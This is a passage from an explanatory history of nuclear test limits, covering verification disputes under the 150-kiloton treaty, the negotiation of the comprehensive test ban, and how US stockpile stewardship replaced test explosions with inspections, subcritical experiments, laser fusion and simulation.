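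The larger Soviet tests may have had an innocent explanation, although they looked like an attempt to exploit a more lenient method of estimating yields. Halving every estimate corrects for a difference of 0.75 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.23 magnitude units, between the sites. If the true difference was 0.35, a test at exactly 150 kilotons would still have looked like about 220 under the new method. Soviet designers might also have begun to use their full allowance, as American designers did.

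In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. This does not prove that every test stayed below the limit, because a single estimate was too uncertain to settle a close case. But a long series of tests above the limit would have stood out, since random errors tend to cancel over many estimates.

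The dispute had become circular because the Reagan administration would not recommend ratification until the Soviets accepted better verification, and the Soviets had no duty to release the calibration data until the treaty was ratified. Declared yields might not have persuaded the sceptics anyway, since a government willing to cheat could also lie about the yields of its old tests.

### Measuring each other's explosions

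The administration's preferred solution was CORRTEX, a method that measures yield at the site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole 10 to 15 metres from the one that holds the weapon. When the weapon explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gives the yield without any assumption about the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismic station.

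The two countries tried this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both explosions were near the limit, and seismic stations also recorded them. Each explosion gave seismologists a magnitude and a yield measured on site, and they needed both to set the constant for that area and reassess earlier tests there. One explosion at each site was a small sample, but it was far better than using a constant from another continent.

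The experiment also showed that two hostile governments could let each other's technicians work beside a live nuclear weapon. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols for on-site yield measurement, seismic monitoring and inspections, and the treaty finally entered into force that December. The United States held its last test less than two years later, so the full verification system covered very little American testing. The treaty remains in force, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes an American concern that small Russian experiments may have breached its notification rules.

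On-site measurement had drawbacks, which grow as the limit falls. CORRTEX restricted the size and contents of the canister that held the weapon and its instruments, which worried the American laboratories even at 150 kilotons. Feiveson and colleagues noted that for a limit of one kiloton, the cable would have to be within two or three metres of the weapon, and the two countries' technicians would have to work almost as one team. They proposed seismic stations inside each country instead. Three Livermore officials, Miller, Brown and Nordyke, replied that these stations would need calibrating too, that nobody could yet calibrate them reliably at one kiloton, and that a host who knew the true yields could exploit any consistent error. They cited the quarrel over the 150-kiloton limit as a warning that disputes over compliance damage trust.

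### What a lower limit would have stopped

Critics of testing wanted a limit far below 150 kilotons. In 1987 three of them proposed allowing unlimited tests under one kiloton and about one test a year of up to 15 kilotons. They expected that a strict one-kiloton limit would prevent new types of weapon above a few kilotons. If designers used the larger yearly test for development, they might slowly produce new weapons of perhaps 30 kilotons. Even a modestly improved version of an existing warhead took about ten tests to certify, which would have taken about a decade at one test a year.

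The laboratories seem to have agreed about which limits would hamper their work. Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, wrote in 1977 that tests below five or ten kilotons could do little to improve the arsenal, as opposed to maintaining it. Miller, Brown and Nordyke opposed any reduction from 150 kilotons and doubted that a laboratory could keep up its skills without a full range of experiments. These objections fit the technical evidence, although the laboratories had an interest in more testing. A one-kiloton limit would have kept designers from firing a boosted primary at full power, and even a 15-kiloton limit would have forced them to rely mostly on calculation for the secondary.

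Effects tests depended much less on yield. Equipment 40 metres from a one-kiloton explosion receives about the same radiation as equipment 500 metres from a 150-kiloton one, because radiation weakens with the square of the distance. Most American effects tests were small anyway because small tests cost less.

### How much the limit changed

The limit halted full-yield tests of large warheads. Timerbaev thought neither side lost much, because both had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads by the early 1970s. American warhead performance levelled off in those years because of physical limits, not the treaty. The National Academy of Sciences' committee considered data from tests since about 1977 the most relevant to today's arsenal, and all of those tests took place under the limit.

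The treaty did constrain both countries' weapons programmes. Timerbaev cites press figures of seven American tests above 150 kilotons from 1969 to 1973 and an official count of 18 Soviet ones, so the Soviets gave up more. Soviet weapons officials had asked for several large tests, and American officials thought the large tests still on their list justified a special programme before the deadline. Without the cap, the laboratories would probably have tested some later warheads at full yield and been more confident in them.

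It is harder to find work that the limit slowed. The W87 and W88 entered service, and the United States went on testing more than a dozen times a year. Certifying a weapon took about ten tests, so the number of tests a year probably constrained new designs more than the limit on their yield did. By 1987 about half of American exploratory weapons research went to ideas such as the X-ray laser. New targets explain this better than the yield limit does, because the laboratories justified such work mainly by the wish to attack missiles and mobile targets.

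The clearest effect of the limit was that designers shifted from full-yield tests to calculation. This worked because the laboratories had already run large tests for decades and could still test the hardest part of the weapon. A country that began designing weapons under the same limit would have had no high-yield tests of its own to check its codes against.

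## The decision to stop all tests, 1992 to 1996

In the early 1990s the superpowers, which had until then only limited their nuclear tests, stopped them. On 29 August 1991 Kazakhstan, still a Soviet republic, shut the test site at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had set off 456 nuclear explosions, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. According to Johnson (2013), *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, Russia and France declared moratoria on testing, and the United States followed in 1992. The last American test took place that September, and President George H. W. Bush ended work on new warhead designs the same year.

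Negotiations on a test ban treaty began in Geneva in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could block an agreement. The nuclear powers had reason to hurry because they wanted a permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries have given up the right to nuclear weapons under that treaty, and many of them expected a test ban in return for the extension. When the treaty's members extended it in May 1995, they also agreed to finish the test ban treaty by the end of 1996.

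### How small an explosion should be legal

The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) said they wanted a comprehensive ban, but most also wanted to keep setting off small explosions. They argued about the size limit in private talks alongside the main negotiations. In the spring of 1995, Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, worked out what each government was asking for. Both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that favoured a strict ban. The table combines their findings with the Pentagon's request that summer.

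| Largest yield allowed | Who wanted it in 1995 | What tests of that size would show |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pounds | American negotiators, until August | Whether an accident could cause a nuclear yield |
| About 100 pounds | Britain, reportedly | Much the same, with clearer measurements |
| Tens of tons | Russia | Part of the fission process, before boosting |
| 100 to 200 tons | France | The first fusion in a boosted primary |
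| 300 to 500 tons | Senior Pentagon officials | Whether boosting starts properly |

The largest yield in the table is about 250,000 times the smallest. China would accept a limit of zero, but if the treaty allowed any explosions, it wanted substantial ones, because it believed it was less able than its rivals to work out a weapon's full performance from small tests and computer models. China also asked for the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, which hardly any other delegation supported.

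Cochran and Paine objected to all the exceptions. They argued that a laboratory could use small tests and computer models to prepare a range of new warhead designs, then test them at full scale as soon as its government left the treaty.

### What the JASON scientists advised

The U.S. Department of Energy asked JASON, a group of about 50 scientists, mostly academics, who advise the government, to study the question. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, chaired both of its main studies.

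In the first, *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (1994), Drell, Callan and colleagues reviewed the department's plan to replace tests with better computers and laboratory experiments. They considered such a programme essential under a ban, because the nuclear powers could not give up testing without another way to find and correct flaws in ageing weapons. It would also keep skilled people in the laboratories. Livermore had 29 designers of primaries and secondaries, down from 50 five years earlier.

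The group opposed hydronuclear experiments, which it thought would add very little to what could be learned from X-ray pictures of implosions with no chain reaction. The experiments would also keep the Nevada test site in use, and they were potentially more valuable to countries trying to acquire compact weapons than to the United States. The group found the effects of ten years without testing hard to predict, and thought that a serious problem would probably call for a test with a yield far larger than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

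The second study compared the proposed limits directly. Its members included Garwin and four veterans of the weapons laboratories, three of them warhead designers (Garwin 1995, *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*). In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) examined the performance margin of every type of warhead that the United States planned to keep. This margin is the difference between the lowest yield they expected from the primary and the lowest yield it needed. They judged all the margins adequate and found simple ways to widen each without testing, such as replacing the boost gas more often.

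The case for four-pound experiments was the weakest. To keep the yield that low, designers must alter the primary so much that the experiment can hardly reveal small changes in the real weapon. At best, the experiments could confirm that a warhead was safe in an accident, and the remaining American warheads needed no further confirmation of this. Tests of up to 100 tons would show part of the fission process but end before boosting began, so the results might mislead designers about how the whole weapon would perform.

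The Pentagon's figure of 500 tons made more technical sense. At that yield the boost gas starts to burn, and designers could use the result to estimate, with some confidence, the yield of an identical primary with full boosting. If the laboratories had to rebuild an ageing primary with new parts, they could test one of the rebuilt units to check that the design still worked.

But the laboratories would be rebuilding primaries for decades. A few tests before a cut-off date would improve the computer codes without checking the weapons rebuilt later. Checking those weapons would require testing indefinitely, and the comprehensive ban would become another threshold treaty.

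Garwin also pointed out that nobody had shown that the start of boosting reliably predicted the final yield. If a defect affected the early burn less than the full yield, a faulty primary could pass the test. If it affected the early burn more, a good primary could fail, and the laboratory might redesign it and then need a larger test to check the new design. He added that an explosion of several hundred tons is powerful enough to use as a weapon.

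Raising the limit to a kiloton, the highest the study considered, would have helped little. The scientists thought designers might have to fire the primary at full yield and ignite the secondary to certify a repair to a serious fault. That takes more than about ten kilotons, far above any limit under discussion. If such a fault appeared, the United States could leave the treaty and carry out a useful test.

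Drell and his colleagues also examined past problems that the United States had needed tests to solve. Most came from incomplete or inadequate design work, some of it done with much weaker computers, and the laboratories had since corrected them. An arsenal of proven designs would need fewer tests than one that kept gaining new designs. The argument depended on the study's assumption that the United States would not want new designs.

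Critics on both sides of the debate questioned the group's judgment. In the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, opponents of the ban noted that Drell had chaired a panel in 1990 that considered tests necessary, and that he had still defended that view in 1992. The end of new warhead design may explain some of Drell's change of view. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, complained that many members, including Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department, and that the department had not asked the group which of its own expensive new projects were essential. His criticism bears more on the group's support for those projects than on its technical case against small tests. Still, the department had commissioned the study and preferred simulation to testing, so the group's conclusion suited it.

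### Why the United States chose zero

In June 1995 senior Pentagon officials asked to resume underground nuclear tests with yields of up to 500 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Seeks to Resume Underground Nuclear Tests* (1995). Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary replied that computer models could maintain high confidence in the weapons. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also opposed the tests, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported later that month.

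France announced on 10 August that it would accept a complete ban, and the next day President Clinton said that the United States would seek one too. His adviser Robert Bell explained the decision in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that the country would need no tests once the stewardship programme was complete, in about ten years. They disagreed about an unlikely emergency before then, in which the laboratories found a flaw so serious that they had to re-engineer a whole warhead that the country could not do without. The laboratories would then want to test the new version up to the start of boosting.

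The Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow 500-ton tests in that emergency. Clinton's advisers thought they had very little chance of negotiating such a treaty, because every country at the Geneva talks would have had to agree to it. Clinton instead promised that he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the emergency arose.

The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers, but Bell insisted that the agencies had made a unanimous recommendation. The Pentagon did not get the tests, but the compromise addressed one of its earlier concerns. It had wanted an easy way to leave the treaty after ten years, because a future president might hesitate to describe a faulty warhead as a threat to "supreme national interests", the usual ground for leaving an arms treaty. The administration had dropped that proposal in January 1995. With his new promise, Clinton made clear in advance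 that a faulty warhead could be reason enough to leave.

The promise was the last of six safeguards attached to the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995):

- a stewardship programme with a broad range of continuing experiments
- modern weapons laboratories able to attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume testing if the treaty stopped binding the United States
- research to improve the monitoring of other countries
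- better intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes
- readiness to withdraw if the defence and energy secretaries reported that they could no longer certify a critical type of warhead with high confidence

Several of the safeguards resembled those of 1963, but the stewardship programme replaced underground tests. Technical progress remained an aim, since the second safeguard calls for programmes "on which continued progress in nuclear technology depends". Clinton also ordered an annual certification of the arsenal and asked Congress for at least a decade of support. By 1997 the government planned to spend an average of about 4.5 billion dollars a year on the programme over the next five years, according to Garwin.

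Clinton conceded that existing monitoring could not reliably detect very small tests, and promised to improve it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Status of Negotiations*, his negotiators sought a ban on nuclear explosions of any yield but insisted that the treaty allow the work needed to maintain American warheads. Russia and China gave up their demands, and the final text contains no yield threshold and no exception for peaceful explosions.

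### The last French and Chinese tests

China had never joined the moratoria, and it tested once or twice a year while negotiating the ban. France planned up to eight tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and May 1996 and carried out six. Bell said the United States had offered to share its computer simulations, but the French president, Jacques Chirac, called his decision to test irrevocable.

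Jacques Bouchard, who ran the military side of the French atomic energy commission, justified the series that August in a French newspaper article that Garwin quotes. He wrote that France would have to rebuild its warheads after about 20 years and wanted robust designs that would still work if production varied slightly. He said the tests were mainly to qualify those designs, and denied that France wanted smaller weapons or new effects.

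Chirac also presented the tests as the last step before France relied on simulation. A French parliamentary report of 1993 had argued that the country would need new simulation facilities, that building them would take about a decade, and that France should then hold tests to calibrate them. A treaty in 1996 made that timetable impossible. The tests could provide data for checking later calculations, but France had to collect the data before the facilities were built. The warheads it later deployed drew on this last series.

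Garwin thought France could manage without the tests by rebuilding its existing warheads to their original specifications. But he was willing to accept a short, final series if it would persuade French officials to stop for good.

China's gain is less clear. It feared that other countries could learn more from small tests than it could, which suggests that it wanted results at larger yields before the ban. It stopped testing in 1996. The rush to test before the ban was far smaller than the American and Soviet one of 1958. This time both of those countries had stopped early, and they had far more old results to draw on than France or China.

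### India's objection

India argued that the ban would be unequal. The advanced nuclear powers could keep improving their warheads with computers, laboratories and data from old tests, while a country such as India, which had tested only once, in 1974, would lose the most direct way to develop its own. India also wanted the treaty to include a timetable for nuclear disarmament.

One Indian draft would have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing fission or fusion material, whether by chemical explosive or other means. This would have forbidden laser fusion, one of the main laboratory tools in the American plan, but not computer simulation. Garwin supported a strict ban but would have exempted fusion research, because much of it aims at civilian energy.

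Western States Legal Foundation, an American disarmament group, made a similar complaint, arguing that laboratory experiments planned as substitutes for weapon design tests were "contrary to the spirit, if not the letter" of a test ban. In 1994 Drell and colleagues had foreseen that other governments might suspect the United States of using stewardship as a cover for new weapons. They wrote that less advanced countries might underestimate how much the lack of tests would limit designers, and they recommended more openness and international cooperation.

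India was right about the law. Garwin noted in 1997 that the treaty lets the nuclear powers keep developing weapons, even entirely new types, as long as they do not explode them. He thought that nobody would fully trust new designs without tests, but if Goodwin is right about what simulation has since made possible, India judged the future better than he did.

The treaty's binding article forbids only explosions, but its preamble describes ending them as a step toward disarmament, because a ban would limit how far states can improve their weapons and would stop work on advanced new kinds. The Heritage Foundation's Baker Spring, who opposed the treaty, also thought the stewardship programme was incompatible with its purpose. In Spring (2012), *New Study Fails to Resolve Differences over Risks to U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, he read the preamble as a plan for disarmament by decay, which the programme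 was meant to prevent. His conclusion goes too far, because a laboratory can keep an old warhead working without improving it or designing a new type.

India blocked the treaty text in Geneva in the summer of 1996, so Australia took it to the United Nations General Assembly with 127 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. All five recognised nuclear powers were among the 71 countries that signed it on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

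### The Senate vote of 1999

American opponents of the treaty had nearly the opposite worry from India's. Clinton sent the treaty and the six safeguards to the Senate in September 1997. Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it, according to *Statements Supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a State Department fact sheet from International Information Programs. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, but in October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, with one senator voting "present".

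Bailey and Scheber (2011) summarise the opponents' reasons in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a study that argues against ratification. Opponents thought that nobody could verify or enforce a zero-yield ban, doubted that American warheads would stay reliable for decades without tests, and saw little evidence that the treaty would stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They also objected to its unlimited duration.

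India feared that the advanced powers would use simulation to go on improving their weapons, while the senators feared that simulation would not be good enough to keep old weapons reliable. Both fears could be partly justified, because designers may be able to refine a familiar warhead by computer and still be unsure how decades of ageing and replacement parts affect it. The JASON scientists had written in 1995 that accumulated changes might eventually reduce confidence in the arsenal. By 1999 only seven years had passed since the last American test, so neither side had much evidence about the long run.

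The opponents were right that verification could miss very small tests. But the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) restates an earlier finding that countries with little testing experience could not use hidden or low-yield tests to master more advanced weapons than they could develop without testing. That finding did not cover Russia and China.

### Why the treaty is still not in force

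The treaty takes effect only when all 44 countries named in one of its annexes have ratified it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018) counted eight that had not. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times reported that the treaty had 179 parties at the end of August 2026, but the same nine countries still had not ratified it. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. American ratification alone would therefore not bring the treaty into effect.

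## How simulation and small experiments replaced test explosions

The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to judge whether ageing warheads still work without the help of test explosions. They do this through stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines inspection, computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

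The work runs in a cycle. Inspectors take warheads apart and look for changes, and scientists measure how the changed materials respond to shock and heat. Engineers implode mock-ups and small assemblies containing real plutonium. They also use lasers to reach temperatures that high explosive cannot produce. Programmers build the results into codes that simulate a whole explosion, and check those codes against the records of old tests. Each year the laboratory directors state whether they still trust each type of warhead.

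According to the National Academy of Sciences, engineers can still test nearly all of the roughly 6,000 parts in a typical American weapon, and the official reliability figure depends entirely on those parts. The laboratories have always certified the nuclear parts as 100 percent reliable, provided that everything around them works within its tolerances. Much of the work of stewardship aims to justify that certification.

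The effort is expensive. For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, about 19 billion dollars for weapons work. That sum also pays for new factories and warhead production, so it is not directly comparable with the 4.5 billion dollars a year that the government planned for stewardship in 1997.

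### Taking warheads apart

The United States began regular warhead inspections in 1958, when it introduced weapons with sealed plutonium cores, called pits. Inspectors choose warheads at random, X-ray some and dismantle others. By 2002 the rule was to withdraw 22 warheads every two years from each type with at least 500 in stock, and 21 from each smaller group. The aim was a 90 percent chance of catching any flaw that affected a tenth of the warheads of one type.

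The number 22 follows from simple probability. If one warhead in ten has the flaw, the chance that all 22 are sound is 0.9²², or about 10 percent, so the sample has about a 90 percent chance of including a flawed one. That chance falls to about 68 percent for a flaw in 5 percent of warheads, and to about 20 percent for a flaw in 1 percent.

Inspectors examine the nuclear parts and cut up one warhead of each type a year. They rebuild about 30 percent of the sampled warheads with instruments or stand-in materials instead of nuclear parts, and the military then drops the bombs or launches the missiles as it would in war.

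Test explosions could never have done this job. To get the same 90 percent assurance by testing, the laboratories would have had to explode 22 warheads of each type every two years. For the seven main types in the American arsenal in 2012, that comes to 77 tests a year. In its last decades of testing, the United States conducted fewer than 20 tests of all kinds a year. The ban therefore did not hamper this part of the work.

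An inspector can find a crack or a patch of corrosion but usually can't tell whether it would reduce the yield. The inspection programme also competes for money with more glamorous projects. Its funding fell from 195 million dollars in 2007 to 158 million in 2009, then rose to 239 million in 2011. In 2012, the National Research Council's committee was "gravely concerned" that recent inspections had not produced the data designers would need to judge ageing in the future.

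### Measuring how materials age

Plutonium slowly damages itself through radioactive decay. Each decaying atom knocks its neighbours out of place and leaves a little helium in the metal. When the laboratories stopped testing, nobody had much experience of very old plutonium pits, because the armed services had usually replaced weapons before age became a problem.

In 2002 the best estimates of a plutonium pit's life were above 50 years. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore then sped up the ageing of plutonium samples and measured the results, and by 2007 a JASON review of their work had set a lower limit of 85 to 100 years. A pit made in 1985 would reach the bottom of that range in 2070. The laboratories found no critical problem, but wanted further work on corrosion and on the stability of plutonium's crystal structure.

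Other experiments measure how a material's pressure, density and temperature change together when squeezed very hard. Scientists press tiny samples between diamonds, and at a facility in Nevada they send shocks through plutonium and uranium. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, does similar work with powerful electrical pulses at its Z Machine. The measurements replace guesses in the weapons codes. But a small sample under an even shock is much simpler than a pit collapsing inside a warhead, where materials mix and flow past one another.

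### Implosions without a nuclear explosion

Engineers study the collapse by building a mock-up of a primary, firing its high explosive and taking X-ray pictures as the metal moves. Los Alamos does this at its Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test Facility (DARHT). "Hydrodynamic" means that the metal flows like a liquid under such pressure. DARHT has two X-ray machines set at right angles, so scientists can see whether an implosion is symmetrical. The first machine started work in 1999, and scientists first used both together in an implosion experiment in December 2009.

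According to the National Research Council, scientists at DARHT can follow an implosion until just before a real weapon would explode. They then compare the position of each component with the computer's prediction. If the two disagree, either the code is wrong or the designer who ran it made a mistake, and scientists find this out years before anyone would need the weapon.

The pit in these mock-ups is made of a stand-in metal because a full-size implosion with weapon plutonium would cause a nuclear explosion. The stand-in flows much like plutonium, but plutonium has an unusually complicated structure, and no other material behaves exactly like it.

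Subcritical experiments use real plutonium, so they supply some of what is missing. *Answers from underground* (Gibson 2025), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, describes the Nevada complex where they take place, almost 1,000 feet below the desert. Workers drilled its first shafts in 1968 for a nuclear test that was later cancelled, and the laboratories carried out a nuclear test there in 1990. After the moratorium began, Los Alamos engineer Ron Cosimi suggested using the tunnels for experiments that would still be allowed.

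For each of the early experiments, workers mined a separate alcove and sealed it with grout afterwards. In 2003 they installed Cygnus, a pair of X-ray sources that was planned for a single experiment but is still in use. The explosions now take place inside steel vessels, so crews can reuse the room and bury only the vessel.

The United States conducted its 34th subcritical nuclear experiment on 14 May 2024 (Kimball, *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*, 2024). The first took place in 1997, so the average is little more than one a year. Before 1992 the laboratories often conducted as many full nuclear tests in a month as they now conduct subcritical experiments in a year. Subcritical experiments yield far fewer results than testing did, and each takes a good deal of preparation. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the work begins with a physics question about plutonium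 and the data that would answer it, before anyone designs a device.

Chris Frankle, a Los Alamos physicist, calls the experiments "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium". Cygnus has trouble with the last part of the implosion, when the metal is densest and the result matters most. In 2014 the laboratories agreed that they needed better data on this late stage, and they are building two machines to get it:

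- ZEUS will fire a burst of neutrons into plutonium at the moment of compression. The neutrons will split some atoms, and detectors will pick up the gamma rays that this releases. From these, scientists can work out how close the plutonium came to sustaining a chain reaction. They expect ZEUS to be fully working within a few years.
- Scorpius will be an accelerator about 400 feet long that takes four X-ray pictures in quick succession near the end of an implosion, including implosions of complete assemblies. The laboratories expect it in the early 2030s. Crews must carry it down the shaft in pieces that fit into the lift.

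Neither machine will show what happens after a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, so no permitted experiment on a real primary can reproduce boosting, the source of most past reliability problems.

The programme also goes beyond maintenance. Russ Olson, who manages the Nevada experiments for Los Alamos, told Gibson that his staff were "evaluating new concepts and answering new questions regarding weapons design". Nevada National Security Sites' *NNSA successfully executes subcritical experiment at NNSS' PULSE facility* states that the series that began in May 2024 is meant to serve both warhead modernisation and stewardship. This supports part of India's complaint during the treaty talks, though an experiment that helps a designer understand a new warhead falls well short of showing that the warhead works.

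### Fusion in the laboratory

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore reaches conditions that no high explosive can. It fires 192 laser beams into a small cylinder. The heated walls give off X-rays, which crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium until the fuel fuses. The process resembles both boosting and the compression of a secondary. In 2022 NIF became the first laboratory to achieve ignition, meaning the fusion released more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

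The record yield is 8.6 megajoules, from a shot on 7 April 2025, up from the previous record of 5.2 megajoules in February 2024, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). The lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules, so the target returned about four times what it received. This ratio ignores the much larger amount of energy that the laser system consumes, as the Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) points out. That loss matters for power stations but hardly at all for weapons research.

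A yield of 8.6 megajoules equals about four and a half pounds of TNT, slightly more than the four-pound limit that American negotiators once wanted for nuclear explosions. It is still about 70 million times smaller than the largest test allowed under the 1974 treaty.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) has begun to replace effects tests on military equipment. In a Los Alamos experiment there in 2025, scientists cut windows into the cylinder around the fuel capsule to let some of the X-rays escape. According to Qubit's Hungarian news report *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026), the capsule still ignited and produced 2.4 megajoules, and the laboratory plans to bombard test materials with such X-rays. Brunton, NIF's director, reports in the presentation *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026) that the staff had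 already used a fusion shot to help certify that the planned W87-1 warhead can survive hostile radiation.

The National Academy of Sciences' committee noted that laboratory radiation sources had started to replace underground effects tests before the moratorium because they were cheaper and easier to use. For some effects, the laboratory sources were also more accurate, since the radiation from an underground test was very different from that of an enemy weapon.

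NIF is a poor copy of a warhead in other ways. Its capsule is tiny and contains no fission stage or high explosive, so designers have to use codes to extrapolate from the capsule to a weapon. NIF's own history shows that codes can be wrong. The 2012 committee recorded a plan to achieve ignition within two years. Simulations had predicted that the first campaign would succeed, but the capsules released far less energy than their designers expected, and ignition took about a decade longer than planned.

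Designers then improved both the codes and the capsules by repeated trial. Simulations suggested that sharp boundaries in the capsule's tungsten layer made the shell mix with the fuel and cool it. Engineers made the tungsten content change gradually instead, and the new capsules released up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the most similar older one. But a code that fits one shot may still mispredict the next, because a capsule close to its ignition threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences. The first shot of an improved design produced 5 megajoules, and a repeat with a better-made target and better laser delivery produced the record 8.6. According to the National Academy of Sciences, no warhead in the American arsenal operates near such a threshold, which is one reason to trust calculations of warheads more than early predictions about capsules.

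The facility is also wearing out. Brunton explained that by February 2026 damage to its optics had forced staff to limit the laser temporarily to 1.9 megajoules, and that they were repairing the 32 most damaged beamlines first. In April NNSA (2026) approved the next stage of an upgrade that would raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. Brunton expects the upgraded machine to start operating in 2032, if it is funded, and to produce yields above 30 megajoules, the energy in about 16 pounds of TNT.

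### Computing the whole explosion

Only a computer can now put all these pieces together, but the codes designers used before 1992 had two limits. Most treated a warhead as perfectly symmetrical, which reduced the arithmetic. The codes also contained adjustable numbers in place of physics that nobody could calculate, and designers set those numbers to make the results match nuclear tests.

That was good enough for a new weapon in perfect condition, when designers could always test one. It is much less useful for an old weapon. A crack or a patch of corrosion sits on one side of a part, so a code has to model the warhead in three dimensions to estimate its effect, which takes far more computation.

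In the mid-1990s the Energy Department set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, or ASCI, to buy the machines and write the codes. In 1996 its first large computer, ASCI Red at Sandia, became the first in the world to pass a trillion FLOP per second. In November 2024 Livermore's El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on the standard speed test, making it the fastest machine on the public list. At those speeds El Capitan could finish a year of ASCI Red's work in about 20 seconds. Weapons codes speed up less, because they spend much of their time moving data and the standard test does not.

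The National Research Council's committee found that computing power had grown about a hundred-thousandfold by the time of its report. It warned that computers built in the usual way would run into limits of memory and electric power before reaching 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the department would need new kinds of hardware. El Capitan passed that mark with chips that combine ordinary processors and graphics processors. Since no test ban limits computation, the laboratories could buy as much computing power, their main substitute for testing, as Congress would pay for.

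Faster computers produced useful results early. In 1999 Livermore used an entire supercomputer for 20 days to run the first three-dimensional simulation of a primary's explosion. The researchers used the result to identify the cause of a test failure that had puzzled designers for more than 20 years.

Programmers first make sure that a code solves its equations correctly by running problems simple enough to solve by hand. They then check whether the equations describe the real world by comparing the code's results with DARHT's pictures, subcritical experiments and, above all, the archive of American nuclear tests. Failed tests are especially useful because a code has to get the details right to predict how far a bad design fell short, while many slightly wrong codes could predict that a good design will work.

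Simulation therefore depends on the records of more than 1,000 American tests. Without them, the laboratories would have far less reason to trust the results of their codes. A test record is a fair check on a code only if the programmers did not use it to tune the code, because a match proves much less once the code has been adjusted to fit. More computing power cannot supply new records, and the United States has not run a full-scale test since 1992.

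| Tool | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead inspection | Cracks, corrosion, badly made parts | Whether a defect would reduce the yield |
| Materials experiments | How samples respond to age, shock and heat | How parts behave together in a warhead |
| DARHT | The shape and timing of an implosion | Plutonium's own behaviour, or any nuclear yield |
| Subcritical experiments | Real plutonium driven by high explosive | Anything after a chain reaction takes hold |
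| NIF | Burning fusion fuel, and materials under intense radiation | Fission, or the effect of a warhead's full size |
| Weapons codes | A complete explosion, including defects that nobody ever tested | Physics that the programmers left out or got wrong |

### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

The laboratories express their confidence in a warhead by comparing two quantities. The margin, M, is the distance between the best estimate of some property, such as the yield of the primary, and the lowest value at which the weapon still works. The uncertainty, U, is how far wrong those two numbers might be. According to the National Research Council, confidence is high if M divided by U is well above one, and low if it is close to one or below.

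The real figures are secret, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a secondary needs a primary yield of 100 units and the best estimate is 120. The margin is 20 percent, and if the uncertainty is 8 percent, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 20 / 8 = 2.5. If ageing then cuts the margin by 5 points, the ratio falls to 15 / 8, or about 1.9, and the laboratory has a reason to act even though it still expects the weapon to work.

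It can raise the margin or reduce the uncertainty. Replacing the boost gas more often might restore the 5 points of lost margin, while better experiments might reduce the uncertainty from 8 percent to 6, which also brings the ratio back to 2.5. A new X-ray machine in Nevada and a fresh supply of tritium can therefore have the same effect on certification. If inspectors see too few warheads and the uncertainty grows to 12 percent, a margin of 15 gives a ratio of only 1.25.

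U is hard to estimate. In many cases designers know the minimum yield only from "calculations of uncertain validity", as the National Academy of Sciences put it. If the true minimum in the example were 110 instead of 100, a primary that yields 120 would have a margin of about 10 points, and the ratio would drop to 1.25 with no change in the warhead. The laboratories include such possible errors in U, but they have to estimate them. An expert who underestimates the uncertainty gets a ratio that is too high and can't detect the error from the calculation. The ratio is also not a probability of failure.

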